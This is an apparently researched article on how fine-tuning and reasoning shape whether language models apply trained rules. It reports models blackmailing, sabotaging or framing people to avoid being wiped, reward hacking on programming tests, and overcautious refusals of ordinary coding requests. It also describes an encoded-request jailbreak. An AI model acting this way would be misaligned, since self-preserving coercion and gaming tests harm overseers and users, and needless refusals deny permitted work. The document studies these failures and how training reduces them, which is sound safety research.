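The researchers recorded the corrections that the LoRA add-on made in Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights, on 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost all 780 pairs, the two corrections lay along the same line. The researchers then discarded the add-on, trained a single vector directly, called a steering vector, and added it to the model's activations. This vector generalized at least as well as LoRA on three of the four tasks.

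In one of these tasks, the model had learned to choose the safer of two options in many scenarios that never used the word "safe". The vector from its training pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model already had a representation of caution from pretraining, which many other parts of the network use, and that training pushed the activations in that direction. This would explain why the model also described itself as cautious. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that a single vector reproduced a fine-tuned behaviour in held-out tests.

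A rule that works this way would escape cue dependence, because the push is there whatever the customer writes. But it would also be there when the rule does not apply. Let $u$ be the direction in the activations that favours offering store credit over a cash refund, and suppose for simplicity that the preference depends only on $u \cdot h$. Adding $v$ changes it to

$$u \cdot (h + v) = u \cdot h + u \cdot v$$

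The second term is the same for every customer. Suppose that before training, the model's log-odds of offering store credit are −1 for a request after 45 days (a probability of 27%) and −3 for one after ten days (5%). Adding 3 to both raises the probabilities to 88% and 50%. The model now applies the rule to most late requests, but it also refuses refunds to half of the customers who still qualify for one.

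Training has also slightly changed behavior in cases it wasn't meant to affect. In the German reward experiment, training used only prompts about Pangolin, but the other chatbots started speaking German too, though far less often. *Generalization or Hallucination?*, a study of five language models, attributes both the correct inferences and the false conclusions that models produce after fine-tuning to the same tendency to associate concepts that appear together, whether or not one follows from the other.

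The constant-vector account has limits. In all four tasks, the models learned from examples rather than from a described rule. In two of them, the model learned about a city or a function under a code name such as "City 12345", and the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of that name, so the name still triggered the constant push, much as the name Pangolin did. On those two tasks, an add-on covering all the layers barely generalized, while one on a single well-chosen layer did. It is therefore uncertain how far ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model produces constant pushes.

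*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives evidence that training on documents has a similar effect. It covers 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from generated articles and reports. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of unrelated web text, and the average difference revealed the subject of the training. When they amplified this difference in a model trained on false facts about baking cakes and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began a cake recipe. Removing the difference made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the difference, but sometimes made the models learn the intended content less well.

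### Rules that should apply only sometimes

Most rules have conditions, so the crucial test is whether adding the same vector to every prompt can produce conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested this in their fourth task, where the model had to take risky options when the prompt contained a certain trigger and safe ones otherwise. They added a trained vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was there. On new examples like those in training, the model was right almost every time.

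They suggest that this works through attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from earlier ones. The last token sends out a query, and each earlier token has a key. How strongly the last token attends to the trigger $T$ depends on the match between the two:

$$(W_Q (h + v)) \cdot k_T = (W_Q h) \cdot k_T + (W_Q v) \cdot k_T$$

Here $W_Q$ is the part of the weights that computes queries and $k_T$ is the trigger's key. If the second term is large, the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger and pick up a preference for risk from it, but only when the trigger is present. In a preliminary check, restoring the original queries at every layer stopped the trigger from working.

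But the model failed the out-of-context part of the task, which was to report that its behaviour depended on a trigger. With the vector, it scored lower than the original model, and LoRA also failed. So the researchers showed that a constant vector can make behaviour depend on a condition when the inputs are familiar, but not that the model had learned the condition in a way it could use elsewhere. The trigger was also an identifiable piece of text, whereas a vector for the refund rule would need some feature of the message that already represents lateness.

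Developers usually teach a rule's conditions by adding counterexamples, such as customers who ask within 30 days and get a refund. Studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, suggest how this can go wrong. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common ways of preventing emergent misalignment, including mixing in harmless data. With all three, a model could look well behaved in standard tests but still behave badly in contexts that resembled the original training data. The bad behaviour seemed to have one part that was always active and another that needed a cue, and the remedies mostly removed the first.

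*ContextLift* (2026) measured how strong the cue can be. After training on bad advice about computer security, law or medicine, models gave misaligned answers to 34–38% of unrelated questions. Mixing in general safety examples cut this rate to 1.9–5.6%, but adding one sentence that evoked the original subject raised it again, to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Repeating the same safety examples did not help. Replacing half of them with copies altered to counter this effect reduced the cued rates to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%, though the models still gave bad advice when asked for it directly.

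These models learned from examples of bad advice, not from a written rule, so the comparison with the shop is loose. But it suggests that counterexamples can turn a tendency that affects every input into one that affects only inputs resembling the training data, which may not be the inputs the rule covers. If every late request in the shop's training data was about shoes and every timely one about coats, the assistant could refuse timely requests for shoe refunds and grant late ones for coats. The developer would need late and timely requests about the same products, in the same tone, so that they differ only in date.

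## Can reasoning before answering find a rule that the input does not bring to mind?

A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, can supply a cue that the input lacked. Suppose the shop's assistant reads the complaint about the Easter boots and first writes, "The customer wants a refund. Easter was in April and it is now June, so the order is about two months old." Unlike the customer's message, this text names a refund and a length of time, so it looks much more like the conversations about late refunds in the assistant's training data.

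### Why the intermediate step has to be written down

Reasoning can also help after a model has found the right content, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed in a 2023 follow-up to their experiments on invented biographies. They took models that had learned the biographies and could give everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy, and fine-tuned them on questions such as "Was Anya born in an even month?" for some of the people. Even after 25,000 examples, the models failed on the same question about everyone else, although there are only 12 months to sort into two groups. The models succeeded if they wrote the birth month, such as "October", before judging whether it was even.

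Models that had to answer immediately did not improve when they were trained on examples with the month written out, or when they were made better at recalling facts. Models also struggled with comparisons. After 2.5 million training examples, they barely beat guessing when asked which of two people had the higher-ranked attribute, with 100 possible values.

The order of the written words mattered too. Some models could name a person's employer and then the city where the person worked, but failed when the question asked for the city first. In these biographies the employer determines the city, so the models had to write the employer's name before they could name the city.

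This difficulty does not arise when the content is in the prompt. GPT-4 could tell whether two numbers up to 12 had an even sum without writing the sum out. But it often could not say whether a well-known politician was born in an odd year unless it wrote down the year first. This was still true of GPT-4 and Llama 3 in May 2024. Evans notes that newer models need written steps less, so the size of this gap in 2026 is uncertain.

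Judging a case against a stored rule has a similar structure. The model must recall the 30-day limit from its weights and compare it with the age of the order. Unless it reasons first, it must do both at once, whereas a rule in the context would already supply the limit. A shop with a single limit could train the assistant to go straight from "45 days" to store credit without recalling the number 30. The parallel is closer if the limit is 14 days for electronics, 30 for shoes and 60 for loyalty members, because the assistant then has to look up the right number for each case, as the biography models had to look up a month for each person. An assistant that gives its verdict before its reasons would be in the same position as the models that had to name the city before the employer.

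### What the extra text contributes

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking lets large models recover about half of the facts they have stored but cannot recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights, and asked each 2,000 questions from two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Most of the questions ask for a single fact.

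They measured how often a model gets a question right at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The gap between answering with and without reasoning persisted up to 100 attempts and often widened. If reasoning only made unlikely answers more likely, the gap would have shrunk with more attempts, because even a fact with a 2% chance per attempt turns up within 100 attempts 87% of the time. So reasoning must also have let the models reach answers that they would practically never have given without it. Weaker models gained the most.

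Reasoning could have helped by giving the model more computation, since each extra token takes another pass through the network. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy at one attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified. A single "Let me think." did less well, so the gain did not come merely from switching the model into its reasoning mode. The benefit on this benchmark declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

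The other mechanism depends on what the reasoning is about. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name if it had to answer immediately, but it answered correctly when it reasoned first and listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues call this "factual priming", meaning that writing down related facts makes the needed one easier to retrieve. To test it, they extracted the facts from each reasoning text, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. The model did considerably better with these lists than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it named the tenth king correctly when given the first nine, but named the seventh when given the meaningless text.

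The figures for a single attempt show how much each mechanism might add:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler in place of reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only attempts whose reasoning stated facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only attempts whose stated facts were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

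The last three rows come from a separate analysis, so they are only roughly comparable with the first two, but they suggest that filler accounts for most of the gain on a single attempt. The researchers based their conclusion that priming causes most of the benefit on results over many attempts, where filler helped much less than real reasoning. A customer gets one answer, so the content of the reasoning may matter less to the shop than that conclusion suggests, at least for facts.

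Priming can also mislead. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in the reasoning with a model that could search the web. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when every stated fact was correct and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Some of the remaining gap may also reflect attempts that were going wrong anyway, since the researchers observed false facts rather than inserting them.

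If rules behave like these facts, the greatest danger for the shop is that the assistant will reason from somebody else's plausible policy. An assistant that writes "customers usually have 60 days" in its reasoning will probably grant the refund. But the shop can check a policy more easily than someone can check facts about Nepal, because it has the document that states the correct one. It can compare the policies quoted in the reasoning with that document and discard answers based on a wrong one.

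### Training a model to quote the rule to itself

OpenAI built a training method on this idea and used it for its o-series reasoning models. The method, described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), teaches a model the text of its safety specification and the habit of reasoning about that text before answering. The purpose is to save computation and, as Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, to keep the model from missing an instruction in a long prompt.

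The method has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Collect requests that carry a label for their safety category. Put the part of the specification for that category in the prompt, and have the model reason about it and answer. A second model, which also has the specification, filters out poor results.
3. Delete the specification from the prompt, and fine-tune the model on what is left: the request, the reasoning and the answer.
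4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a grader that has the specification to score the model's responses.

Deleting the specification is the crucial move. Let $x$ be a request, $k$ its category, $s_k$ the matching part of the specification, $c$ the reasoning and $r$ the answer. The model generates $c$ and $r$ with $s_k$ in view, but the fine-tuning loss leaves $s_k$ out:

$$-\log p_\theta(c, r \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, c)$$

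The reasoning $c$ quotes or paraphrases the policy. To reduce the first term, the model must recall that policy from the request alone. To reduce the second, it must give the right answer once the policy is written out. So the method makes the model turn an internalized rule back into something like an in-context rule by writing it out.

The earlier findings on facts suggest that this is a good way to store a rule, because the request always comes before the policy, the model has to predict the policy text, and many different requests lead to the same text. In the shop's case, the developer would put the refund clause in the prompt beside the boots message, let the assistant work out that the answer is store credit, and then delete the clause from the prompt before training.

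However, the label in the second step helps select the relevant part of the specification. During data generation, each request already has a label, such as self-harm or fraud, and the model receives only the matching text. Once the model is in use, nobody labels the user's message, so the model must pick the relevant part itself from everything it has learned.

Training does teach the shop's assistant to choose the right section to some extent, because the reasoning it imitates always cites the right one. But in most of these examples, the choice has already been made. The prompt in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), for example, tells the model to cite the relevant excerpts and leave out irrelevant policies. Reasoning written under that instruction will seldom weigh two sections against each other and reject one. If the assistant learned only from such examples, it would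 get little practice with a late return that is also a damaged gift.

The same study compared training on detailed rules with training on simple rules with example cases. The detailed rules made models less helpful and did not consistently make them safer, while the simple rules with cases generalized better. This fits the idea that situations are the natural cue for rules, though cases could also help for other reasons, such as showing where a rule stops applying.

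*Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) instead makes choosing a section an explicit step. Its framework trains a fixed list of serious risks into the weights and has the model classify each request before answering, and the class determines the response. Choosing from a short list of categories is closer to recognition than to open-ended search, but the classification step doesn't help when the model puts a request in the wrong category.

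The reinforcement learning stage does little to check which policy the model chose. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, the grader is given the request and the final answer but not the reasoning, because penalizing a model for its thoughts could teach it to hide them. So a refusal gets the same reward whether the model recalled the right policy, the wrong one or none.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted attempts to trick it better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while also refusing fewer harmless requests. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training method contributed. The full paper, *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), adds results from training with parts of the method removed. Fine-tuning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement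 learning refined it. These benchmarks score final answers, so they don't show at which step a model failed. To find that step for the shop's assistant, the developer would have to check which clause the reasoning quotes.

### A model that writes its own cue

OpenAI's published example from o1 shows how reasoning can lead a model to a rule that the input obscures. A user shifted every letter of a request 13 places along the alphabet and told the model not to print the decoded version. The request was for a way to pay that the police could not trace, but the encoded text shared no words with any policy. In its reasoning, the model decoded the message letter by letter, wrote the request in plain English, and noted that the user wanted to avoid the police. It considered the policy on helping people break the law only after these steps, and then refused.

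OpenAI chose this example, so it clearly shows that reasoning can produce its own cue, but not how often this happens. The policy came up after the plain restatement, which matches the policy's wording far better than the scrambled letters did. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, suspects that something like this explains most of the method's success, with the model working out what the user is really asking and then checking that against the rules. He also points out that the tricks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that do not reason this way.

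*ARMOR* (2025) directly trains a model to restate the request. The model first identifies any trick in it, then states the user's core intent, and then compares that intent with the safety policy. ARMOR keeps the policy in the prompt, so it tests only whether restating the request helps a model apply a rule, not whether it helps the model recall one.

A simpler method uses the same cue in every conversation. SafePath, as *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes it, starts the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let's think about safety first" and lets the model continue from there. The shop's equivalent would be a line such as "Which of our policies apply to this message?" This would give the assistant a reason to look for a policy, which the boots message does not, but it would not tell the assistant which policy to look for.

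### Reasoning that never reaches the subject

Priming works through related content. The model found the tenth king because the question was already about the kings of Nepal, and everything it wrote stayed on that subject. Reasoning about unrelated subjects doesn't help the model recall a rule in this way. Suppose the assistant reads that the boots have been "nothing but trouble" and writes, "The customer is unhappy with the quality." It may then discuss repairs, the manufacturer's warranty and care instructions for leather. Each sentence about faulty goods makes another more likely, so the model may never recall the refund clause.

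*MortalMATH* (2026) tested models on messages in which a user asks for help with mathematics while showing signs of serious danger, such as falling through the air. Reasoning models carried on with the problem, while a Llama model stopped. The researchers suggest that training rewards reasoning models for finishing a solvable problem and almost never for leaving one unsolved. This is compatible with the explanation from priming, since a page of algebra mostly calls up more algebra. The reasoning models did not act on the signs of danger even though these were in the input, so they should be even more likely to miss a rule whose cue is fainter.

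Longer reasoning can also entrench a mistake. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but models did better without it when they were limited to wrongly flagging fewer than one in 100 safe requests. The researchers also tracked, token by token, a model's estimate of how likely a request was to be unsafe, and found that further reasoning could make it more confident in a wrong classification. This resembles the effect of false facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, since a model's later output depends partly on what it has already written.

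The way a model restates a request can also keep the model from recalling a rule. OpenAI's later paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two prompts that asked its o3 model for the same dangerous information, one worded innocently and the other with obvious malice. The model fully answered the first and refused the second. Its reasoning had focused on what the user seemed to intend, and the relevant policy took effect only when the intent looked bad. OpenAI changed the training to put more weight on what the answer contains and to let models give a partial answer at a safe level of detail. Similarly, if a shop trained its assistant on complaints from obviously dishonest customers, the assistant might recall the limit only when a customer sounds dishonest.

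### Unsafe behaviour that survives the training

A model that has learned to reason about its rules does not always do so successfully. Pathmanathan and Huang applied the method to six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using training examples written by larger reasoning models. They then drew eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers usually contained reasoning too.

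The researchers traced these failures to the original models. For each answer $r$, they compared the internal state $h$ of the trained model with that of the model before training, at the last token of the answer:

$$\text{sim}(r) = \frac{h_{\text{trained}}(r) \cdot h_{\text{original}}(r)}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}}(r) \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{original}}(r) \rVert}$$

Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, as if the training had changed the model less in those cases. Choosing the least similar of the eight answers cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, whereas choosing at random made almost no difference. After reinforcement learning, choosing the least similar answer still cut the success rate by 22% to 48%. However, it also lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by 8% and 11%.

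This is good evidence that the models still had the old behaviour and sometimes fell back on it. It does not show whether they failed to recall the policy or recalled it and disregarded it. The students were also small and learned from other models' reasoning, while OpenAI's models are much larger and learned from reasoning by a model of their own kind. In a separate test, Anthropic found that two 32-billion-weight models still misbehaved in 48% and 14% of cases after training with a baseline modelled on the fine-tuning stage.

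*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* reports a similar pattern in models that had learned only to refuse, without reasoning about a specification. On unfamiliar attacks, their results improved markedly as the researchers sampled more answers and kept the best one. The models had the safety knowledge they needed but did not consistently use it.

For the shop, one correct reply is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has mastered a rule. If it offers store credit for the boots in six out of eight attempts, about a quarter of the customers who send that message will get the wrong answer. The developer would need to send each test message many times and read the reasoning behind the failures to see whether the refund clause appeared in it.

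## Do trained safety rules hold in situations unlike their training?

The harmful inputs in those experiments were requests, like the ones the models had trained on, but a model that works with tools may face situations that its safety training never covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude models behave in such situations and which kinds of training improved their behaviour.

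The main test uses fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as a company's email agent. It learns from the emails that the company is about to wipe it and that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. In every dilemma, the harmful step would protect the model or the goal in its instructions, and nobody mentions a rule. Claude 4 models sometimes took that step, as did models from other companies.

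The reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues quote suggests that the failure comes after recall, even though the emails look nothing like a training conversation about blackmail. One model noted that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", called the case an ethical gray area, and went ahead because the wipe would end its ability to pursue its goal. The researchers report that models that choose blackmail often reason like this. Such a model has recalled the relevant idea and then failed at applicability judgement or compliance.

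### The chat format and the AI's name as cues

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other parts of training might have done so, or the safety training might never have taught the model how to act in these situations. They now think the gap in safety training is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data used to train Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used models for chat. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo the improvement, though it probably would have if it had caused the misbehaviour.

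*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

Kutasov and colleagues believe that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where safety training leaves a gap. On their account, the emails resemble the opening of a thriller, so the model continues the story as an AI in science fiction might. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives this some support, since its experiments linked training text about misbehaving AIs to worse behaviour afterwards.

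To test the idea, the researchers changed the AI's name in the research scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although the rate was still quite high under its own name. Since only the name differed, it must have acted as a cue for the trained behaviour. This matters to the shop, which may well give its assistant a different name.

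After training models on documents about the constitution, the researchers also found that the models scored differently on questions about their values when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained when the training also included good sample answers, and even Claude Opus 4.5 had it. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character. We would also expect this gap if the model had stored much of the material as facts about Claude, since "you" is a different cue.

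The format of the input seems to have a similar effect. The researchers took training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the user's message, added tool descriptions and longer, more varied developer instructions. The tools were of no use in answering. Even so, reinforcement learning that included these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas faster than plain chats did, by a small but significant margin. Because the tools and instructions changed together, the effect of the tool descriptions alone is unclear.

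An incidental feature of a prompt can also bring out a trained behaviour where it doesn't belong. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in commercial models. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary function whose description included the words "voucher" and "invoice". When the researchers reworded the prompts that had produced the worst failures, the models still failed tens of percent of the time, so the cue was some general feature of the prompt and not its exact words. Because their method searches for failures, it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would meet one.

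### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Anthropic first tried to fix the problem by training on near-copies of the test. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant declined the harmful step, but training on them helped surprisingly little.

The researchers then added instructions to the prompt while the model wrote its responses, and deleted them before training, much as deliberative alignment deletes the specification. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant declined both with and without the instructions, but was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations with them. For example, an assistant that could have altered performance data wrote that doing so would falsify records, and planned to object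 through proper channels.

The best dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, asks how far to raise the limit on automated defences that work without human approval. The assistant declines to name a number, explains why people at the company should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

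| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, assistant declines | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses written under the best instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the large set of near-copies with about a 28th of the tokens. It also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models showed a similar difference. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, which the blackmail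 test alone would not have revealed.

(The 1% for the advice data is an inference from the researchers' comparison of versions of that dataset; in their introduction they give the rate as zero.)

That comparison also shows that the advice data worked because of how the responses were rewritten. Anthropic had Claude draft each response and then rewrite it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the untreated model's 22%. The dilemmas were the same, so exposure to them can't explain the gain. The researchers believe the reasons in the responses matter more than the actions. By "reasons" they mean the explanation the user sees, because they had turned off the models' private reasoning. Their view is plausible, but they did not test the reasons in isolation, and the rewriting could also have improved other things, including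 tone and judgement.

### Reciting the constitution or acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues next tried to teach the constitution itself through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents such as articles, podcasts and stories instead of conversations. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's current constitution gives an argument for every value or rule, so there is plenty of material for such documents. Training on the documents taught the constitution's contents better than training on the same material as questions and answers. The researchers suggest this is because models get used to learning from documents during pretraining, while chat training mainly teaches them how to use what they know.

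Training on a large set of documents, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, including what the AI was thinking and why it acted as it did.

To check whether the model had learned to recite the constitution without acting on it, the researchers compared many experimental models on factual questions about the constitution, open questions about values, and blackmail. Models that knew the constitution better also gave better open answers and blackmailed less, and the researchers conclude that the models had internalized some of the content. Differences in how much text the models had trained on weaken this evidence, because more documents could improve recitation and reduce blackmail independently. Recall and open answers also didn't always improve together,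 since reinforcement learning improved only factual recall.

A team at Google DeepMind found a similar gap when it applied these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The team's early models got better at naming the traits in the training documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. Training on advice conversations still improved the model's behaviour in long adversarial exchanges and in tasks with tools. This supports Anthropic's main result with evidence from another company's model.

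Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested a finite set of scenarios, so Claude Opus 4.5's 0% rate of harmful behaviour on the dilemmas doesn't rule out such behaviour elsewhere. They ran most experiments on small and mid-sized models, and the results may depend on Anthropic's own training process. They can't fully explain why training on documents works better than training on chats. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

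OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) suggests that training on documents about good AIs isn't always enough to improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well, and another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. The two differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In tests with tools, neither differed on average from a model that had seen no such documents. In chat tests, both kinds of document often helped equally, perhaps because both made AI misbehaviour come to mind more easily. OpenAI gave these models no safety training afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the documents would have made such training more effective.

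### Documents first, then examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested a method that trains a model on documents about its specification after pretraining, and then on examples of the behaviour. They argue that examples alone do not determine what the model should learn from them.

Li and colleagues use cheese preferences to illustrate how the same training examples can fit several rules. Sample conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie fit a liking for affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses. They wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values, and trained two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, each on documents about one specification. They then fine-tuned both models on identical cheese conversations. The affordability model preferred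 cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed a weaker effect.

The conversations about cheese contain no cue for an opinion about transport, so the documents must have supplied the link. The experiment is good evidence that text describing a value can determine what a model learns from examples. It is weaker evidence about recall, because a model that has learned to prefer cheap things doesn't need to remember a sentence about affordability each time it chooses.

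Li and colleagues then tested their method on dilemmas like Anthropic's, in which an email agent discovers that it may be replaced. They wrote a specification that explains how fear of shutdown can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples were single exchanges with a user and involved no tools. They compared the method with their deliberative alignment baseline, which trains on examples with written reasoning but no documents.

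| Model | Before | Examples with reasoning only | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Documents alone produced much weaker results than these. Examples without written reasoning, given after the documents, worked better than examples with reasoning but no documents. So the models didn't need to practise reasoning about the specification to benefit from it.

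The documents' advantage shrinks when there are many examples. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. But on Qwen3, examples with reasoning eventually caught up. Both methods came so close to zero misbehaviour that the test couldn't separate them, and a harder one might still show a difference. For a developer with a few hundred sample conversations, the documents are probably worth using.

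### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind each, and the third, about as long as the second, split the rules into many subrules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas compared with the bare rules.

Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action, which the researchers call policy misuse. This happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Subrules reduced these rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations reduced them to 2% and 0%. A model that reinterprets a rule has already recalled it, so the improvement here is in judging whether the rule applies. In the shop, an assistant might decide that a complaint about faulty boots isn't really "a refund request" and send the money. That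 reading would be harder to defend if the assistant had learned that the limit exists because the shop can't resell old stock.

Later work casts doubt on how general this is. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave a model the same rules with no reason, with the reason that its constitution assigns them, or with a reason grounded in a value. The three versions led to similar behaviour. When the researchers then rewarded the models for breaking a rule, the models learned to break it and usually argued that it didn't apply, whichever version they had learned. The value in this experiment was loyalty to one country, a much odder basis for a rule against harm than the explanations Li and colleagues wrote. The study also covers a single model, with one training run per version of the rules. The result is still a reason not to rely on explanations if other training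 works against the rules.

Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore the models' earlier behaviour. If they had merely failed to recall the rules, this should have helped a lot.

### When a behaviour stays with its prompt

A model can also learn a behaviour that depends on the prompt it trained under. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits and used them in other conversations. When the researchers added the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left it out of the test, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without them.

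They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so that training has less reason to change the model in general. The formula for the loss shows why. If the model gives the next token a probability $p$, the push to raise that token's score is

$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial\,\text{score}} = 1 - p$$

Suppose the model would start its answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The instruction then reduces the push to learn Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its original size. Nothing in the prompt makes the capitals more likely, so the push to learn those stays strong.

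The prompt doesn't have to name the behaviour if the model has already learned to connect the two. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to later training prompts then worked nearly as well as the plain instruction. The same method worked less well with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

The separation isn't perfect, because some prompts that never appeared in training could still bring out the suppressed behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed examples. Other researchers had already applied the idea to reinforcement learning, and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated their result. Jose and Stastny rewarded a 70-billion-weight Llama model for cheating on programming tests, and it became misaligned in other ways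 too. A prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the wider misalignment.

Jose and Stastny then tried to build the same protection into the weights. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents presenting such cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model described cheating favourably and defended this view when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. In another experiment, documents linking cheating to a particular style of moral reasoning did steer what the model learned from the same rewards. Jose and Stastny propose that documents can create new associations more easily than they can override old ones, such as the one between cheating and bad character. In-context content therefore worked where the internalized version did not, even though the model could state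 and defend the internalized version.

These studies concern habits and beliefs, but they suggest removing a rule from the prompt before training a model to follow it. If the shop leaves the refund policy in the prompt of its training conversations, the policy already makes the offer of store credit predictable, and the assistant may learn little that lasts once the policy is gone. Deliberative alignment avoids this by deleting the specification before training. Kutasov and colleagues used the reverse effect by placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses, which made those responses more surprising. They report that this reduced misbehaviour further.

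### Better recall or a changed disposition?

Anthropic's gains may have come from the models getting better at recalling the rule that a situation calls for. Or the training may have changed the models' behavior in general, much as adding the same vector to their activations on every input would, so that they do the right thing without recalling any rule.

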